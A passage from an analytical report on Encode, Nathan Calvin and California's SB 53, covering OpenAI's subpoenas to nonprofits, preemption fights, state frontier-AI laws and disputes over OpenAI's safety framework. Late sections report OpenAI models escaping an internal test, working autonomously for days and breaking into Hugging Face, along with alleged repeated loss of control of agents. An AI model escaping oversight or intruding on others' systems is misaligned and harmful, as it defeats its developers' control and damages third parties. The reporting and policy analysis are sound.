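| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
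| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Any role Musk had in the Midas Project's open letter | Yes |
| 9 | Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No, but mainly about his bid |

Six of the nine requests fit Kwon's explanation reasonably well. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is a less obvious target than Musk or Meta, but requests 2 and 3 at least name the people and organisations OpenAI was asking about. Requests 5, 6 and 7 are not limited to named people or organisations.

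In request 7, OpenAI asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including documents about any involvement by Musk in Encode's work on the bill. This wording makes Musk's involvement only an example of what OpenAI wanted, so the request also covered messages about SB 53 that had nothing to do with him. The lawyers could have written it more narrowly, as they did with request 8, which also has an "including" clause but is limited by its opening words to Musk's involvement with the open letter. If they had limited request 7 in the same way, Calvin could have answered that he had nothing to hand over.

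Calvin wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests names these groups, but Calvin described the requests' effect accurately. A text to a senator's aide about an amendment is a communication concerning SB 53, and so is a student volunteer's message about how to promote the bill. An email from a former OpenAI employee about the whistleblower clause would fall under request 7, and one about the restructuring under request 6. OpenAI would have learned which of its former employees had been talking to Encode and what they had said.

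### Kwon's defence

Kwon called the subpoena routine. He wrote that Encode had inserted itself into active litigation, and that third parties who do that are subject to standard legal processes. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He wrote that an amicus argues one question without becoming a party, and that it is highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for doing so. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief in the case, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her next. He acknowledged that he was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on the Not For Private Gain letter.

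Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims, which accused Musk of harassing the company, gave it a right to relevant evidence from third parties. However, the requests had to be well founded and narrow, and he thought these were neither. That distinction seems right. Kwon was correct that companies routinely subpoena outsiders, but asking an amicus for everything it has written about a bill is not routine.

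Calvin overstated his case as well. He called the lawsuit "unrelated". It was unrelated to SB 53, but it did bear on Encode's campaign against the restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief in it. He also said that OpenAI had no legal right to ask for the information. In American litigation, a party may ask for a great deal, the recipient may object, and if they cannot agree, a judge decides. Calvin objected, and the dispute went no further.

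Kwon's second argument was that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". Page replied that OpenAI only had to read the brief, which included funding information. Both were partly right, because the brief ruled out Musk having paid for it but could not show whether he or another competitor supported Encode in general. Calvin's denial covered Musk but did not name Encode's donors.

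Kwon's suspicion about motive was weaker. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring, so Encode did not need a hidden backer to oppose it. Page added that every subpoenaed group he knew of had publicly criticised Musk.

If Musk had given money through intermediaries, Encode might not have known, and the full donor list sought in request 5 could have helped OpenAI trace it. But request 4 already covered indirect gifts, and OpenAI had offered no evidence of any gift. The full list would also have exposed every donor who had no connection with Musk. Page argued that, because of the First Amendment, nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

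The wording of request 7 drew the most criticism. Jeremy Howard, who had opposed SB 1047, told Kwon that the published text did not seem to support his claims. Kwon replied in a later post that "all" is standard language in such requests, and that lawyers for the two sides then negotiate what the recipient will produce. He said critics were focusing on one word and ignoring hundreds of others that made the real concern clear.

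The problem with request 7 was its subject as much as the word "all". Lawyers often start with broad requests and narrow them, but a request for only some documents would still have been about a bill that OpenAI was trying to change. Kwon also wrote that if Encode had no relevant information, it could say so. That works for the requests about Musk but not for request 7, because Encode had sponsored SB 53 and obviously had documents about it.

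Kwon said the subpoena was not about SB 53, which OpenAI had not opposed. In the same post he wrote that the company had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53. So OpenAI's questions were at least partly about the bill, even if its interest was in Encode's backers.

Kwon and Calvin also described the delivery differently. Calvin described the visit as a surprise, but Kwon said it should not have been one because someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that deputies often work part-time as process servers (people who deliver legal papers). If his account is right, the deputy was working for a private business and not on police duty, which makes the visit less sinister than Calvin's thread suggested. Kwon's account does not affect the argument about what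 the subpoena demanded.

Their accounts of what happened next also differ. Calvin said he sent an objection explaining why he would not provide his private communications, and OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the lawyers on both sides had civil and professional exchanges, in which Calvin's counsel denied having some of the materials and refused to respond about others. Both accounts could be true if the exchanges came before the objection, or if Kwon was counting the objection as one of them. But if OpenAI never replied to the objection, the two sides did not have the negotiation over request 7 that Kwon described as normal.

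### The other subpoenas

At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field identified them as Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Kwon's first explanation did not cover all of them because, as Page noted, LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had filed no amicus brief in the Musk case.

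Kwon's broader reason was that several organisations had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring after Musk sued. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. By this reasoning, almost anyone who campaigned against the restructuring could expect a subpoena. The San Francisco Foundation received one even though it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

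The pattern of subpoenas fits Page's explanation better than Calvin's. Page argued that the groups had all criticized the restructuring, and not all of them had worked on SB 53. The subpoena to Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, which Kwon published, did not mention the bill. The one to LASST reportedly asked about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers apparently set out to investigate opponents of the restructuring and, in at least two cases, also asked about their work on legislation. This would make SB 53 a secondary target, though Encode would have had to hand over the same messages either way.

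James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the recipients would face large legal bills whether they searched their records or fought the subpoenas in court. He also found it hard to see how the question of Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee, and the group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. When he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason.

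### Criticism from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the same day. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", that saying so might put his whole career at risk, and that he was speaking only for himself. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight Musk with public information and had better ways to engage with SB 53. He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also recalled Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise the company, and said OpenAI had then recognised its mistake and corrected it.

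Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who took part in the failed 2023 attempt to remove Altman, praised some of the company's safety work but criticised "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

The journalist Timothy Lee accused OpenAI of "scorched-earth legal tactics", a phrase the AI researcher Richard Ngo called extremely hyperbolic. Lee replied that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He later allowed that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, rather than intending to harass anyone. That explanation is plausible for August, but by October Kwon had read the requests and was defending them in public.

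### The court's view and the end of the case

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties gather evidence. He was probably referring to a dispute over Musk's bid. According to NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI from obtaining Meta bid documents*, Musk's lawyers had complained that OpenAI's demands were expansive and irrelevant to that phase of the case, which OpenAI denied. The court had earlier allowed some discovery on the bid, but in August it said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

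A magistrate judge then blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg, at least temporarily (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling concerned the same subject as request 9 and lends some support to Calvin's complaint about overreach, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could ask Encode about SB 53 or its donors.

Calvin produced no documents. He said to Goldman that Encode had told OpenAI it would not produce any because Musk did not fund Encode. That was enough to answer request 4, but not the requests about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance. Discovery had closed by the time Calvin posted his thread, and Kwon wrote "that's that", though he complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI completed its restructuring later in October.

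Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 30 April the judge paused it after Musk's lawyers accidentally opened the way for wide-ranging evidence about his bid, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). OpenAI therefore had some reason to be interested in the bid, although nothing had connected Encode to it.

The jury threw out Musk's lawsuit, according to a headline in PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The jurors had to consider whether Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had lied to Musk about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also required them to consider whether Musk had sued in time. They did not have to decide whether OpenAI had been entitled to Calvin's messages about SB 53.

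## Federal preemption, political spending and state laws in practice, 2025 to 2026

While Encode was promoting SB 53 in Sacramento, Congress was considering a measure that could have stopped California from enforcing it. In spring 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes a moratorium from ordinary federal preemption, in which federal law replaces state law. A moratorium temporarily suspends the states' power to regulate and need not include any federal rules to replace theirs.

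Encode publicised a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, from every state, opposed the moratorium. Supporters in the Senate tried to save the proposal by calling it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting generally applicable laws and tying it to new federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to LawAI.

An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump, who had called for a single federal standard in November, issued an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. LawAI, which analysed a draft of the order, expected the task force to find few good targets, because there was little federal AI regulation for state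 laws to conflict with and companies that thought they had a case could already have sued. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

### Calvin and the case for one national rule

The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress has usually had three reasons for preempting state technology laws. Conflicting rules can fragment a national industry, a single state can impose its preferences on the others, and federal agencies may have expertise that states lack, especially on national security. The industry cites fragmentation most. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) warned of a regulatory thicket after 38 states passed about 100 AI measures in 2025. Few of those measures concerned frontier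 models, though, and a company can satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

National security is a better argument. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must act because AI is central to defence and foreign relations. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report that a model helps with weapons, but it has no intelligence service to assess the threat and no power to negotiate with other countries.

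In 2024, Calvin told 80,000 Hours that federal regulation would be "much better", and that it would be great if Congress invalidated SB 1047 and set a uniform standard. Encode now says it opposes preemption "without a robust federal standard", which is consistent with what he said then. Neither the 2025 moratorium nor the White House's March 2026 recommendations offered such a standard. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the recommendations proposed overriding state laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

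The Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026, is a harder test. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a description that fits SB 53. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. The draft would also require outside audits, protect whistleblowers and impose civil penalties, according to *US Federal* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues. Its audit rules were stricter than those in California's law.

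Encode campaigned against a preemption bill anyway, backing a petition that urged Trahan not to cosponsor one. The petition apparently began before the draft was public. In the coalition's announcement, Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, said that freezing state efforts would roll back hard-won protections. He did not say what federal standard would make a freeze acceptable. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, another coalition member, argued that modest federal rules would become outdated and stop states from responding to new harms.

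Weissman objects to any federal ceiling, even one that starts out reasonable, and so goes further than Calvin did in 2024. The shift makes sense, because if Congress had made SB 53's terms the national maximum in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits a year later. But an organisation that values the states' freedom to pass stricter laws will find few federal bills robust enough, and Encode would be more credible on this if it said which terms it would accept.

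The draft faced other obstacles. Axios reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies (*What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026), while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI. After the November elections, Londono saw more appetite for regulation among the new members but noted that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). State laws therefore remained the main American rules for frontier developers.

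### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act came first. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Encode credits Billen with helping to advance it. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in late 2025, after changes that brought it close to SB 53. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered the bill down, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California's framework. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the same lobbying a success and said he had done particularly well with governors, who worried about losing AI business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered the California governor's decisions.

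Lehane called his strategy "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade large states to copy one another until their laws amounted to a national standard. The strategy partly vindicated Calvin's 2024 argument that a few big states could set rules for the country. It also gave OpenAI a reason to keep each new law close to the last.

After losing the audit requirement in California, Encode lobbied to include one in Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI endorsed the bill, including the audits, in May 2026. Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws. OpenAI's earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" to him, whereas its support for the Illinois bill looked like a deliberate reset.

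Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's other co-executive director, told NBC 5 Chicago that it was the strongest AI safety law in the country. Annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York terms below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
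|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it has followed its framework. Audits fill that gap, but their value depends on the framework being audited. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points out that a company with a vague framework would probably pass an audit.

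### Leading the Future

Bores's work on the RAISE Act made him a target when he ran for Congress. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with an announced $100 million. Its main funders were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million.

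It spent $8 million against Bores in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Politico reported in *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that rival super PACs favouring strict AI rules spent more than $18 million on advertisements for him. About $12 million of that came from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic. In June 2026 Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

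Calvin thought Leading the Future had lost anyway. He said it had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear much. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed. Some evidence supports Calvin's view. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again, and Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that it might have done better to support Bores. But Bores had more than twice as much outside money on his side. A state legislator who could not count on that much support might still decide not to regulate AI.

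Calvin also connected Leading the Future to OpenAI. In a comment quoted by Obsolete, he said that Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, had been the main spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Lehane had effectively created. He found the two groups' structures very similar. OpenAI said it had given Leading the Future no money or other support and that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. Lehane told Wired that he was not involved in the group's daily operations, though Wired reported that he had helped set it up. The evidence shows that people at the top of OpenAI helped create and fund the group, but not that the company directed it.

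### The "doomer" charge

Critics say the safety movement has hidden backers of its own. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he called a $1 billion operation funded by effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its wealthiest supporters fund work on AI risk. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan newsletter post, accuses the same donors of building a fake grassroots movement to win over conservatives.

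Calvin's career partly fits the description. He worked for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, and he explained SB 1047 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism. He has mostly answered such suspicion by talking about allies and motives. In 2024 he named the union SEIU and the AI startups Imbue and Notion among SB 1047's supporters, and said he worked on AI partly because he found it "extremely cool". He thought many opponents' real fear was that a modest bill would be the first step towards shutting down AI development.

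Weiss-Blatt's evidence may well explain why so many safety groups exist and why their proposals are similar. It is much weaker evidence for Sacks's claim that public distrust is manufactured. Voters also worry about jobs, electricity bills and children, and a few donors could hardly have arranged a 99–1 vote in a Republican Senate. Knowing who pays an advocate also doesn't settle whether a company followed its safety plan, which was the subject of the first public dispute under SB 53.

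### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety thresholds and the safeguards each requires. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

The framework attached several safeguards to that rating. Some protect against outsiders who misuse a model. Others, called misalignment safeguards, protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and apply when the company uses the model widely within its own business. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had said that the document "probably" required misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models.

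OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, shows that the company did not have the full internal safeguards. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, so it could detect harm but not prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

OpenAI explained in a note why it had released the model anyway. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read to mean that every High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards when used internally. It wrote that it had meant they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had no robust test for that ability and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer tasks.

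The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also said OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

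Calvin had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release".

Calvin has the stronger argument. OpenAI conceded that its words could be read the way its critics read them, and SB 53 let it resolve the problem easily by changing the framework and publishing its reasons. Instead, it put a note in a system card. OpenAI's own evidence also left the claim about autonomy uncertain. The same system card reports that the federal testing centre CAISI saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That finding is awkward for a company without a reliable test of long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove the model has it. However, the "probably" in the 2025 commentary suggests that the wording was less clear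 than Calvin thought.

No authority has publicly determined whether the alleged violation of SB 53 occurred, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans, can change them, and must not violate them or lie about them.

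### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had worked independently for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying that the model looked "awfully like" it met the cybersecurity criteria for that level. He also asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The company did not answer that question but promised a technical report. Johnston acknowledged that the threshold's wording was open to argument because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels".

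SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the models were being tested, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. On 21 August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

This was a large change from 2025, when OpenAI asked Newsom to let federal or European commitments substitute for state rules. The proposal was still narrow, because it defined the conduct to monitor as bypassing a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. That definition covers Hugging Face but would leave out agents that took over OpenAI's own computers. For those agents, OpenAI proposed stronger cybersecurity during development.

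In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53 that year. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it met legal requirements. In it, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no loss-of-control category. The company again said it was confident it had complied. This allegation is simpler than the one about Codex because it doesn't depend on a disputed phrase. If the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the tiers, the company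 could still answer that it had assigned them privately.

Anthropic also has two documents. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary safety policy. In February 2026 it dropped the voluntary policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 may encourage such choices. Calvin hoped the law would make the companies' voluntary promises binding, but it has done so only in part, because the companies choose which promises to put in the binding document.

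California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes in its caption, but neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. SB 53 might still become relevant, because a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on the violation of another statute, and the state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

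The state mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards. That is close to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. The case may show whether Calvin or Ball was right about how far existing law covers AI developers, although public nuisance is a different claim from negligence.

### Calvin on disasters and approval before release

In 2026 Calvin repeated his warning that a catastrophe would bring cruder regulation, this time comparing AI to nuclear power. He said in *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?* that if governments did nothing, an accident like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island could make the public far less tolerant of risk, and the rules would "boomerang" to the other extreme. He argued that transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection improve safety without restricting developers much.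 He also said he was grateful to critics such as Ball for asking how governments might abuse their powers.

The months after the break-in fit this prediction only loosely. On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the laboratories to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The proposed slowdown goes much further than anything in the sponsors' laws, but it is a request to companies, and no legislature has imposed it. The break-in also killed nobody, so it was a far milder shock than the accidents Calvin had in mind.

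In May 2026 the White House was considering requiring government approval before companies could release new models, as with drugs. Calvin was cautious about this option, one of the stricter ones, and said in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* that developers also needed to keep monitoring and modifying a model after release. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, objected that many of the worst risks come from models companies use internally, and that a barrier to release would keep those models out of public view for longer. In his June order, Trump asked only for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began the following month in an internal test, where a release rule would not have applied.
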